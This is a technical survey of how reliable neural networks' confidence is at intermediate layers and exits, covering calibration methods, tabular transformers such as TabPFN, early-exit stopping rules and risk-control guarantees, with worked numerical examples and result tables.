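Training fits the output head only to the last layer's hidden states. Suppose the top logit leads the other by 2 in a two-class problem, which softmax turns into 88% confidence. If such predictions are right only 70% of the time in training, the loss pushes the network towards smaller leads. The loss doesn't correct predictions read from earlier layers in this way, so those with a lead of 2 after layer 4 could be right 90% of the time or 55%.

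Without normalisation, longer hidden states also raise confidence. Suppose a linear head with no bias gives logits of (2, 0), and later layers triple the hidden state's length without changing its direction. The logits become (6, 0) and the probability of the first class rises from 0.88 to 0.998, although the later layers have added no information about the input.

Final normalisation removes this effect. If a head uses a state's two numbers as logits, layer normalisation without a learned scale or shift turns both (2, 0) and (6, 0) into (1, −1), so the probability is 0.88 each time. But it also turns (0.02, 0) into (1, −1), which makes very weak evidence look as strong as the finished result. This exaggeration is milder in states with hundreds of numbers, where the evidence for a class is only one part of the vector and confidence depends on how large that part is relative to the rest. Normalisation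 therefore makes layers easier to compare, but it doesn't calibrate their probabilities.

### Entropy in tabular models

Balef and colleagues measured the average entropy of the predictions after each layer of six tabular models, with both the original and the retrained heads. Entropy fell steeply in the early layers, which they interpret as a confident prediction forming early. The original heads' entropy changed irregularly from layer to layer, which was one reason they trained separate heads. It also kept changing, mostly downwards, after both kinds of head had reached a high ROC AUC. Longer hidden states can't explain this later decrease in the second TabPFN and TabPFN-2.5, because each block ends with a normalisation that gives all states the same length.

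A related experiment skipped single layers and measured the entropy of the final output. In TabPFN-2.5, the last layers mainly determined how certain the predictions were. This was less clear in the other models.

Falling entropy shows that predictions are becoming more confident from layer to layer, but they may still be wrong. Suppose a layer gives each of 100 patients one of two diagnoses with 90% confidence. The average entropy is 0.47 bits whether 90 of the diagnoses are right or only 60, but the average log loss is 0.47 bits if 90 are right and 1.42 bits if 60 are. Average log loss and average entropy are equal when probabilities are calibrated, so plotting both by layer would show where a head is overconfident.

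Entropy can also be low simply because one outcome is much more common than the other. In a table where 95% of companies stay solvent, a layer that has learned only this percentage and predicts it for every company has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The retrained heads' entropy is probably more trustworthy than the original head's, because the usual training loss penalises confident errors at the layer being read. But these heads were trained on artificial tables, so their confidence may be inaccurate on other kinds of tables.

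### Overconfidence in trained exits

Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023) found in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* that the confidence of exit classifiers is often unreliable, even though each classifier learns from the correct labels at its own depth. They studied MSDNet, a convolutional network with exits at several depths, all trained together. In use, the network classified each picture at the first exit where confidence was high enough. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.18 to 0.19 for three sizes of network.

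On ImageNet the ECE was only 0.02 to 0.05. The amount of training data seems to explain much of the difference, because networks of the same design had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.18 on Caltech-256. That dataset has pictures of similar resolution but only 23,107 for training, compared with over 1.2 million in ImageNet. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident, which makes it too confident on new pictures.

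Meronen and colleagues combined two remedies, neither of which retrains the network. The first is a Laplace approximation for the last linear layer of each exit. Training produces one set of weights, but many similar sets would fit the data almost as well. The approximation describes them with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights, which is wide in directions where a change hardly affects the loss. For each picture, the method draws a number of possible logit vectors z⁽ˡ⁾, for example 50, and averages the resulting probabilities:

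p = (1/n) · Σₗ softmax(z⁽ˡ⁾).

If the trained weights give a lead of 3 in a two-class problem, confidence is 95%. If three draws of the weights give leads of 6, 3 and 0, their average confidence is 82%, because the lead of 6 raises confidence by less than five points while the lead of 0 lowers it by 45. The draws differ most for pictures whose features the training data constrained poorly, so confidence falls most for those pictures.

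The second remedy averages the predictions of all the exits reached so far:

p_k(average) = (w₁p₁ + … + w_k p_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where w_m is the amount of computation needed to reach exit m. At the third exit of the smallest CIFAR-100 network, the weights are about 55% for that exit, 30% for the second and 15% for the first. The network has already computed these predictions, so averaging costs almost nothing.

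They also divided each exit's logits by a temperature, a number chosen on held-out pictures. These are the results for the smallest networks, averaged over a range of computing budgets:

| Version | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.25% | 0.182 | 68.15% | 0.019 |
| Temperature | 69.06% | 0.079 | 68.15% | 0.019 |
| Laplace and temperature | 69.06% | 0.073 | 68.10% | 0.015 |
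| Averaging | 69.97% | 0.080 | 68.27% | 0.055 |
| Averaging and temperature | 69.99% | 0.028 | 68.25% | 0.038 |
| All three | 69.84% | 0.017 | 68.31% | 0.052 |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement in calibration comes from the temperature and the averaging, and the higher accuracy comes from the averaging. The Laplace approximation adds fairly little. In the largest CIFAR-100 network, the temperature alone gave a lower ECE (0.059) than the temperature with the Laplace approximation (0.075).

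On ImageNet there was little miscalibration to correct, and averaging made the smallest network's calibration worse, probably because averaging differing predictions tends to lower confidence, which is harmful if confidence was already about right. In the largest network, averaging lowered the ECE from 0.050 to 0.028.

The change is larger at a single exit. At the second-to-last exit on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 69.08% to 70.90% with the full method, but the share of pictures whose correct class had a probability below one half also rose, from 33.3% to 36.5%. Both can rise because, with 100 classes, the top class can have a probability far below one half.

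### Calibration by depth

Confidence does not become more reliable with depth in every network. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, attached a classifier to each of the eight layers of an MSDNet and trained the classifiers and network together on CIFAR-100. Expected calibration error (ECE) increased with depth, although the deeper classifiers were more accurate. A likely reason is that the deeper classifiers can fit the training images more closely and so become more overconfident. In the same study, a vision transformer's layer 5 classifier misclassified a simple photograph of a snake with over 75% confidence, but one picture doesn't establish a trend in the other direction.

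*ADC-RANet* (Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues, 2026) measured average confidence minus accuracy at the eight exits of RANet, a network that starts with a small version of the picture and moves to larger ones if necessary. Unlike ECE, this difference shows the direction of the error, with positive values meaning overconfidence. The paper compared the ordinary network against temperature scaling and MixUp, a training method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog", which discourages extreme confidence.

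| Exit | Ordinary RANet | With temperature scaling | With MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 3 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.16 |
| 5 | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.21 |
| 8 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +0.11 |

The first exit was again the best calibrated, but the calibration gap stopped growing after exit 5. A gap of 0.48 is possible only if accuracy is at most 52%, so the later figures may have been measured mostly on hard pictures, such as those that earlier exits sent on to later ones.

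Kubaty and colleagues averaged the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the intermediate classifiers of each network. The average was 0.21 for an MSDNet on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it was 0.16 for a small vision transformer and 0.18 for an EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network. The good calibration that Meronen and colleagues found on ImageNet therefore doesn't extend to every network with exits.

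Results for language models are mixed too. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3's expected calibration error (ECE) falls with depth for English, but for most other languages a layer shortly before the last is better calibrated than the last. In *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025), the first three layers of BERT-large mostly gave probabilities near 50% on a two-class task. The fourth layer was more confident but not yet reliable, giving the wrong class a probability above 70% in about 12% of cases.

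### Recalibrating each layer

Since the size and direction of the error vary with depth, each layer needs its own correction. Temperature scaling uses a single number T per layer,

p = softmax(z / T),

where z is the list of logits. One runs labelled examples that were not used in training through the network, records the logits at the layer, and picks the T with the lowest log loss. Held-out examples are essential because networks are usually more confident and more accurate on their training data. A T above 1 makes predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. Kubaty and colleagues reduced the average ECE of all three of their networks to 0.02 in this way, although calibrated exits don't necessarily make good decisions about when to stop.

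Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order, so the top class stays the same. (Accuracy changed slightly in the CIFAR-100 results above because different temperatures made pictures stop at different exits.) With two classes, no case can cross the 0.5 threshold, so temperature scaling can't close the gap between ROC AUC and balanced accuracy in the tabular models.

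In the earlier example with four negative and four positive cases, the layer ranked all eight correctly but gave the positive cases probabilities of only 30% to 45%. A temperature of about 1.26 gives the lowest log loss, but it raises the highest of these probabilities only from 45% to 46%. Even a very high temperature would leave every probability just below 50%, so the layer would still label every case negative.

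An added constant, or intercept, can move cases across the threshold. For two classes, the corrected log-odds are

s′ = a · s + b,

where s is the original log-odds, a does the work of 1/T and b is the intercept. Keeping a at 1 and fitting only b to the eight cases gives about 1.27, which corrects all the labels, as the shift of 1.1 did earlier. With more than two classes, each class can have its own constant, and the top class can change. The tuned lens has a similar correction built in, since it adds a vector to the hidden state before the head reads it.

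Mofakhami and colleagues use a more flexible method. They sort held-out predictions at each layer into 50 bins by confidence and record the accuracy in each bin. If predictions with about 80% confidence at layer 3 were right 64% of the time, a new prediction at that layer with the same confidence is given a 64% chance of being right. This can correct overconfidence in one range and underconfidence in another, but it leaves the predicted class unchanged and needs enough examples in every bin. One version therefore replaces each example's result, right or wrong, with the average over the 150 examples closest to it in confidence.

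A search for the best temperature can also be too coarse. Meronen and colleagues tried ten values at the exits of their ImageNet networks and found that 1.0, which leaves confidence unchanged, was best even for the largest network, which had an ECE of 0.050. The nearest values they tried were 0.7 and 1.3, so a finer search might have found a small improvement.

The shortage of labelled rows is a bigger problem for a small table. A hospital with 100 diagnosed patients could hide the diagnoses of 20, give those rows to a tabular model as query rows, and use the results to fit a correction. But an accuracy measured on 20 rows has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, and the model would have 20 fewer support rows to learn from.

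### Changes in the data

A correction fitted on one kind of data can fail on another. Suppose someone fits an intercept for an X-ray classifier at a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, then uses it at a hospital where 30% are. If the X-rays of ill patients look the same in both places, and those of healthy patients do too, every patient's log-odds should be 1.35 higher at the hospital. Without this increase, patients with a stated risk of 10% have a real risk of 30%.

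Blur, noise or a new camera can be harder to correct for because they also change the logits. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, in which calibration applied after training fell short when the data changed, while ensembles of several networks stayed better calibrated. Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method and suggest continually updating the bins with new data, which someone would have to keep labelling.

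Correcting a network's confidence can work if the correction matches the change in the input. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) tested three image networks on pictures with some of the pixels altered. Calibration error tended to grow with the number of altered pixels. Fitting a separate temperature for each level of alteration reduced the largest error in a vision transformer by 95%, to 0.013. The researchers knew which temperature to use because they had altered the pictures themselves, whereas someone with a foggy photograph would first have to estimate the amount of fog.

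These measurements are for final outputs. Probes on earlier layers sometimes classify changed data more accurately than probes on the last layer, but their confidence may still be wrong, because accuracy and confidence can change by different amounts.

### Groups and individual cases

Even on unchanged data, calibration describes groups of cases. Kubaty and colleagues express this with a function Φ that assigns each input x to a group. A prediction is calibrated for these groups if

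p(class | x) = share of the inputs in group Φ(x) that belong to the class.

ECE groups inputs that have the same confidence. Suppose 100 patients' diagnoses all have 70% confidence, and 70 of them are right. The diagnoses might be right for 54 of 60 younger patients (90%) but only 16 of 40 older ones (40%). The confidence is calibrated for the 100 patients together but wrong for both age groups, and we can infer little from it about any one patient.

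Two layers can both be calibrated and still give the same patient very different probabilities. An early layer that has hardly separated the patients may give everyone a 10% risk, while a later one gives this patient 60%. Each figure can be correct on average for the patients who receive it, but the later layer's figure applies to a more specific group. Kubaty and colleagues point out that if every exit gave the true probability for each individual input, all exits would give identical predictions, and the later ones would be unnecessary.

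The group of pictures used to fit the temperature may also explain why temperature scaling helped so little in RANet. A temperature fitted to all pictures is a compromise between easy and hard ones, so if only the hard ones continue to the later exits, confidence there can still be far too high.

### Judging a whole table from the hidden states

In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) looked for signs of unreliable predictions in the hidden states themselves. At each of the second TabPFN's 12 layers, they treated the states of the query rows as a cloud of points and connected each point to its four nearest neighbours. They used zigzag persistence, a method from topology, to track how connected groups and loops of points appear and disappear from layer to layer. They hypothesized that TabPFN forms a few lasting groups when a task is easy and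 many short-lived ones when it is hard.

They generated artificial tables from six shapes, including a distorted circle, a sphere and a knot, and made them harder to classify by adding noise, irrelevant columns and other distortions. Because they had defined the true probabilities, they could check the confidence of each prediction, which is impossible with ordinary data. If TabPFN predicts a class with 90% confidence and its true probability is 70%, the error is 0.20. They averaged this error over all the query rows of a table.

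In 45 runs on the distorted circle, each with 6,667 support rows and 5,000 query rows, the average error rose from 0.022 at the three easiest levels to 0.244 at the three hardest. The error had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of groups that appeared across the layers. Over 180 smaller runs on all six shapes, the correlation was 0.51, so the relationship is much weaker when the kind of task varies.

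The high correlation for the circle is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the difficulty level that the researchers had set. Fragmentation and error may both increase with difficulty. If so, the geometry might add little to what one could learn by testing TabPFN on held-out rows. Comparing tables of equal difficulty would be a stronger test.

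More loop activity in the hidden states went with more wrong predictions for most shapes, but with fewer for the knot (a correlation of −0.47). Hu and Ghelichi suggest that when TabPFN can't untangle the knot, it collapses the knot into a simpler arrangement. A warning based on fragmentation would miss such a failure. The number of groups also depends heavily on the number of query rows, so a threshold set on one table can't be applied directly to a table of another size.

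Fine-tuning did not fix the difficult cases, and at the hardest level it made the model more confident but no more accurate. Hu and Ghelichi propose using their measures to check a whole table before anyone relies on the predictions, and note that the measures don't identify which rows or columns cause the problem. With further testing on real data, a hospital might learn from them that TabPFN handles its table badly, but not which patients' predictions are wrong.

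## Using early confidence to decide when to stop

A network that is already confident after a few layers could stop there and save the remaining computation. Researchers call this early exit. For each input, it works like this:

1. Run the next layer.
2. Use that layer's head to make a prediction.
3. Calculate the confidence or the entropy of the prediction.
4. If the confidence is above a threshold, or the entropy is below one, return the prediction and stop. Otherwise go back to step 1. After the last layer, return the prediction whatever its confidence.

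Suppose the confidence for a picture is 55%, 82% and 97% after the first three layers. With a threshold of 80%, the network stops after the second layer, and with a threshold of 90%, it stops after the third. A lower threshold saves more computation but usually reduces accuracy. *BranchyNet* (2017), an early version for image classifiers, compares the prediction's entropy with a separate threshold at each exit. Many later methods use one confidence threshold for all exits.

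Early exit is also a practical test of early confidence. It can save computation with little loss of accuracy only if confidence is high mainly for inputs whose predictions the later layers wouldn't improve.

### One decision for a whole table

Küken and colleagues tried this with the second TabPFN and the heads they had retrained for each layer. After every layer, they calculated the entropy for each query row, averaged it over all the query rows and stopped if the average was below the threshold. In a two-class task, an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to about 80% confidence and an entropy of 0.1 to about 98%, assuming natural logarithms. These are the averages for 34 small datasets:

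| Entropy threshold | Average last layer | ROC AUC | Change in run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete model) | 12.0 | 0.886 | – |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 0.888 | +0.004 s |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 0.887 | −0.013 s |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.883 | −0.044 s |
| 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.873 | −0.069 s |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.861 | −0.084 s |

At a threshold of 0.3, the model skipped more than a third of its layers and lost only 0.003 in ROC AUC. The strictest threshold made it slightly slower, probably because the extra heads took more time than the few skipped layers saved. On these tables, the largest speed-up without a serious loss was about 1.3 times.

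On five larger datasets, with about 4,000 to 5,400 rows, the model ran up to 2.2 times faster, with an average loss of up to 4% in ROC AUC. About half of that loss came from the phoneme dataset.

Results for single datasets show that the entropy of a prediction doesn't always indicate whether more layers would improve it. At a threshold of 0.3, the model was confident enough to stop at layer 6 on phoneme, even though later layers clearly help there. On a breast cancer dataset, it was too uncertain to stop early at the same threshold and ran all 12 layers for a ROC AUC of 0.729, when stopping at about layer 5 would have given 0.730.

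Averaging the entropy over all query rows can also hide uncertain predictions. If 90 patients have an entropy of 0.1 and ten have an entropy of 0.65, the average is 0.155. With a threshold of 0.2, the model stops for everyone, including the ten patients whose predictions are very uncertain. The rule makes one patient's prediction depend on who else is in the table, and it needs a threshold chosen for each dataset.

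### A decision for each row

In *TABSWIFT*, Liu and Ye (2026) dealt with the averaging problem by letting each query row stop independently. Their model, TabSwift, has 24 layers and, like the first TabPFN, keeps one vector per table row. It also has a few vectors, called register tokens, that can collect information about the whole table.

Liu and Ye froze the trained model and added two small heads to each layer. One predicts the label. The other, the exit head, uses the query row's hidden state and the average of the register tokens to estimate whether the predicted label is correct. The model stops processing the row at the first layer where this estimate reaches the threshold.

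They tested it on 188 classification datasets and compared it with a simpler rule that uses the entropy of each row's prediction:

| Stopping rule | Average layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (complete model) | 24 | 83.98% |
| Exit head, strict threshold | 19.5 | 83.97% |
| Exit head, medium threshold | 17.0 | 83.89% |
| Exit head, loose threshold | 14.1 | 83.70% |
| Entropy of the row, threshold 0.1 | 17.8 | 83.82% |
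| Entropy of the row, threshold 0.3 | 15.3 | 83.67% |

With the loose threshold, the exit head saved 41% of the layers and lost 0.28 percentage points of accuracy. But its advantage over the entropy rule was only about one layer, so most of the savings don't require training an exit head.

Liu and Ye used the number of layers as a stand-in for computing time. This is reasonable if query rows arrive one at a time, because the model can stop completely once it has predicted that row. If it processes 1,000 query rows together, the support rows have to go through every layer that any query row still needs, so the real saving could be much smaller.

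How well early exit works also depends on how the model was pretrained. *ElTab* (2026) reports that a looped tabular transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, loses a lot of accuracy when stopped early if it was trained with a fixed number of loops. ElTab therefore trains its model to predict after any number of loops.

### Why calibration is not enough

Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibrating each exit is the wrong goal for early exit, because calibrated confidence estimates whether that exit's answer is right, while the decision to stop should depend on whether continuing would help.

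The argument starts from the strictest form of calibration, in which every exit gives the true probabilities for every input. The exits' predictions would then be identical, so the network would need only the exit that uses the least compute.

Ordinary confidence calibration is a much weaker condition. It allows the exits to disagree, but it doesn't ensure that later exits are more accurate. Suppose two exits both give 70% confidence for the same 100 pictures, and each is right about 70 of them, so both are calibrated. The second exit may correct 20 of the first one's errors but misclassify 20 pictures that the first got right. Continuing to the second exit would then use more computation without improving accuracy.

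Kubaty and colleagues prove that calibrated exits improve with depth, at least on average within each group, if each exit splits the previous exit's groups of inputs into smaller groups. Suppose the first exit gives 100 pictures a 70% probability of "cat" and 30% of "dog". The second gives half of them 95% for "cat" and the other half 45%. If both exits are calibrated, accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, and the average log loss falls from 0.61 to 0.44. The fall in log loss equals the information that the smaller groups add about the class. They have no method for making exits split groups in this way, and they consider the groups almost impossible to measure for inputs as complex as pictures.

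They propose a different target for the stopping decision: stop if the current answer is correct, or if neither it nor any later answer is correct. Here is how it works for three pictures in a network with three exits:

| Picture | Confidence at exit 1 | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Stop at exit 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | right | right | right | yes |
| B | 40% | wrong | right | right | no |
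| C | 40% | wrong | wrong | wrong | yes |

Confidence can't separate pictures B and C, so a confidence threshold that sends B onwards also sends C through the whole network needlessly. The breast cancer dataset was a similar case for TabPFN. TabSwift's exit head has the same weakness for classification, because it is trained only to predict whether the current label is correct. When the model predicts numbers, Liu and Ye compare the current error with the last layer's error, and this comparison is closer to the new target.

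Whether the network should stop at an exit depends on the true class and on exits it hasn't reached, so the decision has to be estimated. Kubaty and colleagues freeze the network and train a small two-layer network for each exit on held-out images. Each small network takes the probabilities of its exit's top five classes and the probabilities that earlier exits gave those classes, and estimates the probability that stopping is right. This adds about 0.001% to the computation.

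They compared ordinary exits, exits with temperature scaling and exits with this correction. The table gives accuracy when the network may use a quarter, half or three quarters of the full computation on average, and the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over the exits:

| Network and version | 25% | 50% | 75% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small on ImageNet, ordinary | 39.67% | 71.03% | 80.19% | 0.16 |
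| with temperature scaling | 39.40% | 72.04% | 80.34% | 0.02 |
| with the correction | 40.18% | 72.45% | 80.41% | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet on ImageNet, ordinary | 33.99% | 62.16% | 76.88% | 0.18 |
| with temperature scaling | 33.70% | 62.99% | 77.49% | 0.02 |
| with the correction | 34.50% | 63.46% | 77.57% | 0.15 |
| MSDNet on CIFAR-100, ordinary | 71.38% | 75.01% | 75.48% | 0.21 |
| with temperature scaling | 71.92% | 75.30% | 75.46% | 0.02 |
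| with the correction | 73.27% | 75.66% | 75.58% | 0.15 |

Temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE, but it slightly lowered the accuracy of two of the three networks at a quarter of the computation. At half the computation, it raised the accuracy of all three. Calibration can therefore help early exit, but a large improvement in ECE is a poor guide to how much accuracy will change. The correction did best in all nine comparisons, although its lead over temperature scaling was below one percentage point in eight of them.

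This is partly because the researchers chose each exit's threshold so that a planned share of held-out pictures would stop there. Which pictures stop at an exit therefore depends only on how they rank by confidence. If a correction lowered the confidence for every picture but kept the pictures in the same order, ECE could change a great deal while the same pictures stopped at the same exits.

Temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two classes. Kubaty and colleagues give this example with four classes:

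| Picture | Probabilities | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45%, 40%, 10%, 5% | 45% | 59% |
| B | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 40% | 77% |

The scaling moves picture B past picture A to first place in the confidence ranking. A low temperature raises the ranking of pictures whose top class is well ahead of the second, and B's top class is twice as probable as any other.

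This may be why deliberately overconfident exits gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than calibrated ones in another of their experiments. They calibrated the exits of an MSDNet on CIFAR-100 and then multiplied the temperatures by 0.3, which made the exits far too confident. But overconfidence would still cause more errors than planned for someone who sets a fixed threshold of 90% because they expect 90% of the answers to be right.

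A further test separated the effect of the new target from that of adding a small network to each exit. The researchers trained small networks of the same design to predict only whether the current answer was correct. With the top two probabilities as input and a quarter of the computation, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 49.12% with this simpler target and 49.86% with the new one. With only the top probability as input, the two targets gave nearly the same results. The new target therefore seems to help only when the small networks receive more information than a single confidence value.

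These modest gains fit with results from cascades, in which separate models run in sequence until one is confident enough. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that a plain confidence threshold often works as well in cascades as more complicated methods, even though it doesn't depend on what the next model can do.

The correction's output is high for picture C, which every exit gets wrong. Stopping early on such pictures saves computation, but a hospital that treated this output as confidence would trust cases that the network can't solve. The hospital would need a separate, calibrated confidence to decide which cases a doctor should check.

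### Better on average or better for each input

Picture C shows that more computation can be useless, and the lost answers in convolutional networks showed that it can also do harm. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a network that improves with depth on average from one that improves for every input. Improvement for every input implies improvement on average, but the reverse doesn't hold.

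In an MSDNet on CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose at every exit, but the network classified about 30% of the test images correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one. For about 25% of the images, the probability of the true class fell by at least 50 percentage points at some stage. For one image, that probability was about 75% at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, 80% at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero again at the last.

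This matters most when an outside limit determines when the network must stop. A fast phone with time for every exit may give a worse answer than a slow phone with time for only two.

Their remedy combines all the exits reached so far. If zᵢ is a class's logit at exit i, its probability after exit m is proportional to

max(z₁, 0)^w₁ · max(z₂, 0)^w₂ · … · max(z_m, 0)^w_m,

where the weights wᵢ grow with depth. A class with a negative logit at any exit gets a probability of zero from then on. Many classes remain possible at first, so the early predictions are cautious, and probability gathers on fewer classes as exits rule others out. If no class is left, the method uses the current exit's ordinary prediction.

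The method needs no retraining. It cut the share of pictures that lost a correct answer from about 30% to 13% and slightly improved average accuracy on CIFAR-100. In three networks on ImageNet, the probability of the true class did not fall by more than one percentage point for any test picture.

The method makes the early exits underconfident, which raises their ECE. It also works less well with few classes, and for fewer than five, Jazbec and colleagues recommend keeping the most confident prediction so far instead. It therefore suits most of the tabular tasks poorly, since they have two classes. In preliminary tests, the method was also less useful when the network itself determined the stopping point.

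A network whose probability for the true class never falls can still predict badly. For example, a network that always gave the true class a probability of zero would meet the condition.

### What risk control guarantees

A user may care more about how many errors early exit will add than about confidence. Mofakhami and colleagues partly address this by letting the user set a target accuracy, such as 90%. The network stops at a layer if held-out predictions made there with similar confidence were right at least that often. With this rule, a large MSDNet was 73.06% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.24% for a small MSDNet run in full, and used no more computation. The advantage was 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on ImageNet. But the rule relies on accuracy estimated from held-out data and makes no allowance for sampling error.

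Risk control adds such a margin. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, define the risk of a threshold λ as

R(λ) = average loss with early exit − average loss of the complete network.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, this is the increase in the error rate. The user chooses a limit ε, and the method measures the risk on n labelled examples that played no part in training. It then takes the lowest threshold for which

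(n / (n + 1)) · measured risk + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 100 examples and a limit of 5 percentage points, the measured increase can be at most 4.05 points, so early exit can add no more than four net errors. With 1,000 examples, the measured increase can come within about a tenth of a point of the limit. If no threshold meets the condition, the complete network runs on every input.

The guarantee keeps the risk within the limit on average across all possible sets of examples, so a single unlucky set can still lead to a threshold that is too low. A stricter version keeps the risk within the limit for at least a chosen share of the sets, such as 90%. With 100 examples and a limit of 5 points, four image classifiers on ImageNet skipped about 61% of their layers under the weaker guarantee and about 46% under the stricter one.

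Both versions rest on three assumptions:

- The examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The loss has an upper limit.
- The network improves with depth on average.

They don't require improvement for every input, which the CIFAR-100 results rule out. They also don't require calibrated confidence, although better confidence allows earlier exits at the same risk.

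Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. A 5-point increase could fall entirely on one fifth of the patients, whose error rate would then rise by 25 points. The guarantee is also relative to the complete network, so it offers no protection if that network is poor. A version that needs no labels limits how often the early answers disagree with the complete network's, but not how often both are wrong.

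*SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) aims to limit the error rate among inputs that stop early. With a target of 5% on CIFAR-100, the error rate was 6.8% with a fixed confidence threshold of 90%, 7.5% with a fixed entropy threshold, and 4.8% with thresholds chosen by risk control. The 6.8% doesn't necessarily indicate bad calibration, since answers with 90% confidence should be wrong up to 10% of the time. The comparison is also uneven because the risk-controlled network was trained differently. Khazem acknowledges that the formal guarantee concerns low confidence in the true class, which usually, but not always, coincides with an error.

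For tabular models, each table is a new distribution, so a threshold tested on one hospital's table is not guaranteed to work on another's. Few of the 34 small datasets could spare 100 labelled rows for testing a threshold. With fewer than 19 rows, a limit of 5 points on added errors would rule out early exit even if it added none. The assumption that deeper layers predict better can also fail. For example, on the hepatitis data, TabPFN's ROC AUC was higher at layer 5 than at layer 12.

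The data can also change after someone has set the threshold. *Beyond Greedy Exits* describes a method that keeps adjusting the threshold during use, without labels. It tries several thresholds and, over time, more often uses those with the highest reward. The reward is the network's confidence multiplied by an estimate of how reliable that confidence is, minus a penalty for each layer used. On language tasks and tasks that combine images and text, the method made networks 1.7 to 2.1 times faster with a performance loss below 2%. But the reliability estimate comes from a small network trained on the original data, so a change in the data may make the estimate wrong as well as the confidence it is meant to check.
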